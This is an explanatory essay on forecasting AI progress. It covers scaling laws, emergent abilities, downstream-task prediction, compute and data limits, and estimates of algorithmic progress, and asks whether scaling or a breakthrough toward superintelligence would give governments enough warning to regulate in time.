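# Breakthroughs, Scaling and Whether Superintelligence Could Have a Fire Alarm

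## The question and the distinctions it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hold conversations, write software and solve mathematical problems have improved very quickly over the past decade. Many of the largest AI organisations, including Google DeepMind, now aim to match the full range of human abilities. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind treat that goal as a concrete target for the next ten years and ask what might come after it. Advanced AI could arrive through scaling, which means applying more computing power and data to known methods. It could also arrive through a breakthrough, a new method that does what known methods could not do at any affordable scale, or through some of both. The difference matters to governments because the two routes seem to offer different amounts of warning, which affects when to write the rules.

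American politicians and executives are already arguing about when restrictions on AI should take effect. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw "superintelligence", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Two months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that would slow development without stopping it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, which include independent safety tests, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A ban would take effect before anyone had evidence that superintelligence was near, while Amodei's rules would apply to each model separately and depend partly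 on its test results.

### How developers build a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, which learns from examples rather than following rules written by engineers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, images or sound and have it predict missing or upcoming pieces. When it gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over trillions of examples, the network comes to represent grammar, facts and patterns of argument. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For the leading models, the computation alone costs about $500 million.

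The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for good outputs, such as a correct solution to a mathematical problem or a program that passes its tests. They have also begun to train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, so that extra computing power at the time of use produces a better answer. Finally, engineers often add software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and other tools. The result is an agent, a system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

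Progress in AI comes from three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Researchers measure training compute as the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training takes, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Data is the material the model learns from, and algorithms are the design of the network and the methods of training it. According to estimates that Bengio and colleagues collect, training compute for the models that use the most compute has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about two and a half times a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of between two and six each year.

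Better algorithms and more chips can substitute for each other. A laboratory whose new method needs a third of the compute gains about as much as one that triples its hardware. Genewein and colleagues use this to combine several trends into one number, called effective compute. They assume that each year compute per dollar rises by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase a year. Each factor is uncertain, so the product is more uncertain still, and they say the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

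The algorithms input includes both large ideas and small ones. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past gains in efficiency to many incremental changes, and much less to rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind most leading models today. A year of threefold algorithmic progress may therefore contain no breakthrough. Invention and scaling are also not always easy to separate in practice. Training models to write out their reasoning was a new technique, and it gave companies another way to use compute.

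### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. These definitions are adequate for discussion, but authors differ widely on how capable a system must be to count as either.

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence has to reliably outdo groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" would shift every year. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and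 asking it for the answer. On these definitions, a system could be well past AGI and still far short of superintelligence.

Intelligence has an exact theoretical definition, the Legg–Hutter score, named after the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. The shorter the shortest program that describes a task, the simpler the task. The score puts every possible agent on one continuous scale, but no computer can calculate it, and nothing on the scale marks where AGI or superintelligence begins.

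More practical proposals give up some of that generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets out a broad collection of tasks on which to compare a system with people, using the best tests available at the time. It concedes that its picture of intelligence is not exhaustive, and it distinguishes human-level AI from both superintelligence and "recursive AI", meaning AI that carries on AI research without human scientists. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way to add up a person's abilities. Part of this objection is weaker for superintelligence, since the choice of human matters less if the system far exceeds all of them. The lack of a standard task list remains a problem, though, because "nearly all intellectual work" still has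 to be defined.

Real systems have uneven abilities, which makes the difficulty worse. Bengio and colleagues describe models that match experts on examinations in law and chemistry but miscount the objects in a picture. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* that current models are in many ways already superintelligent at mathematics but can fall short in common sense. How close such a system is to superintelligence depends on how much weight one gives mathematics.

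So two people can agree on everything a system does and disagree about whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an example from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Their critics largely accepted the observations but disputed the label. The same thing happened in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from AGI Society, points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Naming a test would not have settled everything either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers'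 standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

The US government has since added a further meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the term now covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and the White House has applied it to a website where people can ask about government services. Trump also asked for a proposed statutory definition within 60 days. In November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026). A law against superintelligence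 would need its own definition, because under the executive branch's usage it would apply to all AI. The debate about warning concerns the older technical sense, a system far more capable than the best humans.

### Source, shape and visibility

People who argue about how much warning there will be often conflate three questions. The first is about the source of progress, whether a gain came from invention or from scaling. The second is about its shape, whether capability rose smoothly or jumped. Researchers call a jump in a measured trend a discontinuity and express its size as the number of years of earlier progress it equals. The third is about visibility, whether the public knows of the gain or only a few people inside one laboratory do.

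Invention and scaling can each be sudden or smooth, and secret or public. It is easy to picture invention as sudden and secret and scaling as smooth and public, but a few hypothetical cases show that other combinations are possible.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a new training method that cuts the compute a model needs to a third, and its rivals adopt it over the following year. The method is an invention by any ordinary standard, but on the estimates above, a threefold saving is about normal for a year of algorithmic progress, so a chart of AI performance would continue much as before. An invention has to be far larger to change the trend. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a method that cut the compute needed by a factor of a thousand would be a discontinuity of three years.

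Suppose a company has no new ideas and trains a larger version of the same model each year. The model's error rate falls steadily. Its customers want it to complete a 100-step job that any single mistake would ruin. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 100th power. A model that gets 95% of steps right finishes the job 0.6% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. To the customers, the change from a useless product to a dependable one would look like a leap, even though it came from known methods and a steady decline in errors.

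So the shape depends on what one measures. Genewein and colleagues mention analyses in which some apparent leaps in AI ability result from the choice of metric rather than a real step in the underlying system. This is a fair caution about theories of how models learn, but it is less reassuring to a regulator, who may care mostly about whether the system can complete the task. Sudden gains can also appear without a new model. Bengio and colleagues cite the sharp improvement in adding large numbers once people prompted models to work step by step.

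A gain from either source can be kept secret. Suppose a company trains a bigger model by familiar means and lets only its own researchers use it for a year. They see the next point on a curve they know well, while everyone else sees no change for a year and then a jump when the model is released. The company could also hide an invention, or publish it, as Google researchers did with the transformer in 2017. Some of this secrecy already exists on a small scale. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level before it was released, and Bengio and colleagues list AI systems used only within the companies that built them among the things outsiders know least about.

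Knowing the source of a gain is not enough to establish its shape or who will foresee it, though some combinations may be more likely than others.

### The simple argument and what it assumes

Someone who treats the three questions as one might argue that if advanced AI comes through scaling, capability will rise along trends people already measure, so governments can wait to regulate until those trends show superintelligence approaching. If it comes through a breakthrough, the argument goes, there will be no such signal, so the rules have to be in place beforehand.

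The way forecasters work gives the argument some support. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict an AI model's error from its size, data and training compute. Genewein and colleagues consider several routes from AGI to superintelligence and think forecasters can fit models to past data for only one of them, scaling. They call true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict.

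If the simple argument is right, governments can also escape what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" by settling a factual question about where progress comes from. The dilemma is that regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed.

But the short form of the argument leaves out some of its premises. The advice to wait assumes that trends show how close superintelligence is. This requires a recognisable point on a curve that corresponds to superintelligence, or to the last safe moment before it. The people who would act on the curve must also be able to see it. A regular trend in some other quantity would not be enough.

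It also assumes that people will believe the signal when it comes. Enough officials and executives would have to accept what the trend implied, early enough that the warning time (the time between a usable signal and the system's arrival) was longer than the response time (the time a government or company needs to turn a signal into measures that work). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that no signal would produce such agreement.

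The advice to regulate first depends on a different premise, that early rules would fit the technology. Legislators who write a rule before an invention exists have to describe something they haven't seen. Suppose the rule covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the invention then delivered the same capability with a thousandth of the compute, the dangerous model would fall outside the rule.

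Both pieces of advice assume that a government can tell which route it is on while it still has time to choose between them.

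## What gradual scaling makes predictable

Waiting for a trend to reveal danger only makes sense if the trend is a good guide to what AI systems can do. A language model's prediction error falls in an unusually regular way as developers add compute and data, and companies rely on this trend when they decide whether an expensive training run is worth the money. But it is much harder to predict from the error alone what the finished model will be able to do.

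### How prediction error falls with scale

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers score each prediction by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and 0.69 if it was one half. A lower average loss over a large body of text means the model predicts that text better.

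Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, the weights described earlier). They found that loss followed a power law. Every doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by the same proportion, about 5%, as long as the model had enough text to learn from. Similar laws held for data and compute, and some of the trends spanned a range of more than ten million to one. A deep, narrow network had nearly the same loss as a shallow, wide one of the same size.

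These returns are steady but small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.05 for compute, which means that halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. They said the curve would have to flatten eventually, although they saw no sign of this in their data.

Their law also turned out to be wrong about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. Under the law, a tenfold increase in compute called for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier experiments' use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than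 it was. As a test, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every task.

A scaling law can accurately describe one method without revealing a better way to use the same compute. Chinchilla also surprised people who forecast test scores. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. On average, 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

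### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

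The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. These values give a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in seven.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. If a developer had ten times as much compute and divided the increase evenly, N and D would each grow by the square root of ten. The penalties would fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss would fall to about 1.86.

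The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the errors worse. The original margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The new fit supports the main practical advice of about 20 tokens per parameter but changes the extrapolation.

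| Training compute | Loss with the published constants | Loss with the re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published constants predict a loss slightly below the lowest loss the re-fit allows for a model of any size. The largest training runs have already used more compute than that, but on different text, so their losses can't be used to determine which set of constants is right. Two curves can be close together over the range with data and still predict different amounts of further improvement.

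This kind of fragility is common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check them. It would help to know why the laws hold, since a pattern without an explanation could stop at any scale. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer what they call the first theory that predicts the data-scaling exponent from properties of the text. They derive it from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions matched experiments, which is encouraging, but the experiments used two collections of text much smaller than the training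 data of a leading model.

### From prediction error to ability

In the worked example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07. People buy models for what they can do, and this improvement might consist of slightly better guesses about punctuation and place names or might include a new ability to find flaws in software. The loss does not distinguish the two because it is an average over billions of tokens.

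*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities appear without warning. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a simple arithmetic test, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, but the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, did much better than chance.

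Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, so even GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a possible need for a new method.

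In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the test gives credit only when all ten are right. If errors are independent, as in the earlier example of the 100-step job, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.8 gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 0.9 it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 0.99, 90%. Improving the accuracy per token by less than a quarter therefore raises the score about eightfold. A model at 0.5 would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

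"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. In GPT-3 and its relatives, the jump in arithmetic became a gradual rise when the researchers counted wrong digits rather than wrong answers. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also created a jump on purpose by applying a harsh score to image networks that had not shown one before.

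This is strong evidence that a strict score is enough to produce a jump, but weaker evidence that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that token errors are not independent, although treating them as independent gives a good match to the observed curves. Wei and colleagues had already found six tasks on which the loss improved while the test score stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict when the score would rise.

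Some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks how models perform on two large sets of examination questions over the course of training. Even with partial credit, performance begins to improve only after the pre-training loss falls below a certain level. Because the loss is fairly predictable, a forecaster who knew that level in advance could estimate when improvement would begin. So far, however, researchers have found such levels by watching models cross them.

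*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a cleaner but artificial counterexample, a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at all unless it has a minimum number of layers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines small models that learn addition and finds that the results fall into two clumps, good and bad, even on a continuous measure of error. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can end up in different clumps, so the average over many runs may rise gradually while each run either acquires the skill or doesn't. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so a smooth average is of limited use for predicting how that model will turn out.

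Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, because getting nine steps out of ten right may not be enough to break into a computer network. But a laboratory that measured success on each step could get more warning, because it could see the full attack becoming feasible well before any model completed one. It would have to know the steps and measure them in smaller models, so it could not use this method to forecast an ability that nobody had thought to test.

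### Forecasting a skill before training

Since that dispute, researchers have tried to predict scores on particular tasks directly, which they call downstream prediction. The results are mixed.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that performance is hard to predict partly because it depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it gets the question wrong even though its probability for the right answer has doubled.

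On one science benchmark, about 90% of questions showed a close relation between compute and the probability of the right answer. The share fell to about 40% when the researchers measured that probability only among the listed options, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. Giving partial credit had smoothed out many apparent jumps, but it did little to restore the relation here and did not make these results predictable. A forecaster also has to model how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale.

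Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that the score improved smoothly as the loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, the score jumped, fell, rose and then fell, fluctuated, or showed no trend. Small experimental choices also affected the results. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one research group's set-up and a clean one in another's, and one task appeared to show no trend because the range of models tested was too narrow. Lourie and colleagues describe this as a finding about current practice, which better methods might improve. Their evidence comes from existing data on fairly small models, so the 39% may not apply more generally.

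More controlled studies give better predictions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy followed simple power laws in training compute once researchers held the other conditions fixed. The paper itself estimates an upper boundary on what models can achieve after post-training, which may be more useful to a regulator. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance from both training compute and the amount of relevant text supplied with the question. Its formula, fitted to versions of one model, also worked on other models across a thousandfold range of compute.

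*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts accuracy with a trained neural network instead of a fixed formula. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not been trained on. But it extends an accuracy curve that has already begun, which is easier than forecasting a skill that has not yet appeared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that benchmark scores generally tend to follow an S-curve, and that forecasting is especially hard before the steep part.

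A model's average error over many tasks is usually easier to predict than its error on any one of them. That helps an investor who wants to know whether the next model will be better overall. But a government worried about biological weapons needs to know about one particular skill, and average error may be little help in predicting it.

### Newer ways to spend compute

Chinchilla's formula covers only pre-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But developers now often train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once customers are using it. They also use compute for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good outputs.

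*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the returns follow an S-curve with a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is now the ceiling, B is the steepness of the curve, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B equals 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid. Ten times as much compute takes it to 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only about three points. A developer who can estimate the ceiling early can avoid paying for that last increase.

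The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours of chip time in training, when the curve is unstable. They also measure success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a good fit does not show how far the skill will carry over to different work.

Most developers run out of compute before they can see the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the observed results almost perfectly. Forecasts for up to twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics and more variable in coding and planning. That is a short extrapolation compared with the trends Kaplan and colleagues found, which spanned many orders of magnitude. The two rules must diverge further out, because the simpler one eventually predicts scores above 100%.

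Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model write out more intermediate steps or make more attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that this has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. When a program can check the answers, the value of extra attempts is easy to calculate. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will find a correct answer within ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, and within 50 attempts more than 99% of the time. If nothing can check the answers, someone still has to pick out the right one, and if the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts don't help. The same trained model can therefore be weak or strong depending on the task and on how much compute its user is willing to use. A forecast based on training compute would not account for this.

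### Data, money, chips and power

All of these curves assume that developers can keep adding inputs. Text was the first input to cause wide concern. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, when leading models were training on around 15 trillion. If datasets keep growing two and a half times a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, they would use up that stock in a little over three years, or around 2028. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections imply a similar limit. They estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is roughly 130 times the compute of a 10^26 run, and would take about three years to reach if compute grows fivefold a year.

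These dates are uncertain because developers can reuse text or generate new material with other models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on each piece of text no more than once, so their formula does not estimate the benefit of repeating it. Caputo, writing in early 2025, also cited press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, though he noted that others disagreed. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that larger training runs were still producing better models, although scarce data may have reduced the returns.

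Money may become a limit at about the same time. At the growth rates given earlier for training compute and compute per dollar, the cost of computation for a leading model rises by a factor of about 3.3 a year. From about $500 million, it would reach roughly $19 billion after three years and $200 billion after five. Companies have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but those data centres also have to serve customers. Growth in training compute will probably have to slow at some point unless chips improve faster or revenue grows enormously.

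The supply of advanced chips also depends on politics, as the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. It is harder to predict when energy will limit scaling. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that a shortage of energy or data will slow progress before 2030, but also that progress will continue at its recent pace or accelerate. A shortage of electricity or chips would be fairly visible to outsiders, because data centres are large and take a long time to build.

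Even a firm limit on pre-training would not limit what AI systems can ultimately do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from compute used when a model is run, where researchers have much less experience making long-range forecasts. The best-tested scaling laws may therefore cover a shrinking share of AI progress.

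## How much progress has come from inventions, and whether another is needed

A scaling law can predict how much better a larger model will perform with the same recipe, but developers keep changing the recipe. If those changes account for most of the past decade's progress, anyone who forecasts superintelligence also has to forecast inventions. If compute accounts for most of it, scaling laws are a better guide. Researchers have tried to separate the two for language models, but this is difficult because the most valuable inventions became far more valuable as developers used more compute with them.

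### Three candidates for a breakthrough

Developers often find useful new methods, but few of these achieve something that known methods could not at any affordable scale. Three changes to language models may be exceptions: the transformer, the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size against training text, and reasoning models.

Before the transformer, many leading language models were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so a detail from the start of a long document has to survive hundreds of updates to be useful at the end. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and calculates how much weight to give each one for each prediction. In training, it can process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin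 of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that at 2017 levels of compute, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute to match a transformer. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume it does now, that gain equals nearly two years of progress.

The Chinchilla rebalancing, towards smaller models and more text, involved no new kind of network or data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that it cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four, equivalent to four to seven months of progress at the same pace. It was a valuable correction, but hardly a breakthrough. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that nobody made it sooner because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and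 finding it took a series of expensive runs.

Reasoning models are harder to classify. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens the written-out steps that led to correct answers. Both reinforcement learning and written-out steps were already familiar. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the older GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. Tenfold is about one year's growth in effective compute, and a large company could probably have afforded it before long, so on this measure the early reasoning models fall short of the strict definition. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* rates them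 higher, ranking them with the transformer on at least some benchmarks.

The first measurement may also understate the method's value. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, and all of the company's gains over 18 months came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. This is an outside firm's claim about a secretive company, but if it is right, an invention made a new kind of scaling possible, and that scaling then produced most of the benefit.

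The method probably needed a large model to work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model gets 64 tries at each problem and succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 47% chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is below 1%. The same idea could have looked worthless on the models of 2019. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the gains from this kind of training probably grow with scale, but considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

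### Taking a decade of progress apart

Researchers compare methods using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old method needs 10^21 FLOP and the new one 10^20, the gain is ten. The gain is written as f(C), where C is the old method's compute, because it may be different for small and large models.

Ho and colleagues assumed that the gain from better methods was the same at every scale. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every token becomes more valuable each year at a steady rate. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which amounts to about a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. Compute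 grew about ten-million-fold over the same decade, and they conclude that this growth contributed more than better methods did.

A fitted trend does not identify the inventions behind it, so Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to find them. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The combined gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap. They then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these together with the measured gain gave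 about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gap widens because, in the fitted curves, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks faster with compute, C, for the transformer (in proportion to C^−0.093) than for the LSTM (C^−0.067). Halving that part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18. Later refinements to the transformer barely changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for an early-style version with four components put back to older designs.

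Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they counted. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold.

They attribute 88% of this total to the transformer and Chinchilla. Gains of this kind multiply, so the fair way to divide them is to count doublings. A gain of 3,360 times is 11.7 doublings. The transformer supplies 8.5 of them and Chinchilla 1.9, which makes 10.4, or about 88% of the total. The transformer alone accounts for 72%, even though its gain of 352 times is only about a tenth of 3,360.

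The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion, and the estimate for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. Over that distance, small errors in slope can greatly change the total. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP and changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two inventions accounted for most of the total in every version of this check, so the ranking is more secure than the total. The researchers also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since few people have tried to scale one carefully.

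Even the central estimate is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues found. Better data, many small inventions or an error in the slopes could explain the difference.

### Why the yearly rates disagree

Forecasters usually want a rate per year, and the estimates vary widely. Ho and colleagues produced another estimate in 2025, using their scale that combines AI benchmarks. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and offers its author's personal guess, which includes post-training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran new experiments, training models with different combinations of model designs and public text collections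 from 2019 to 2025.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, easy benchmarks | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
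| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

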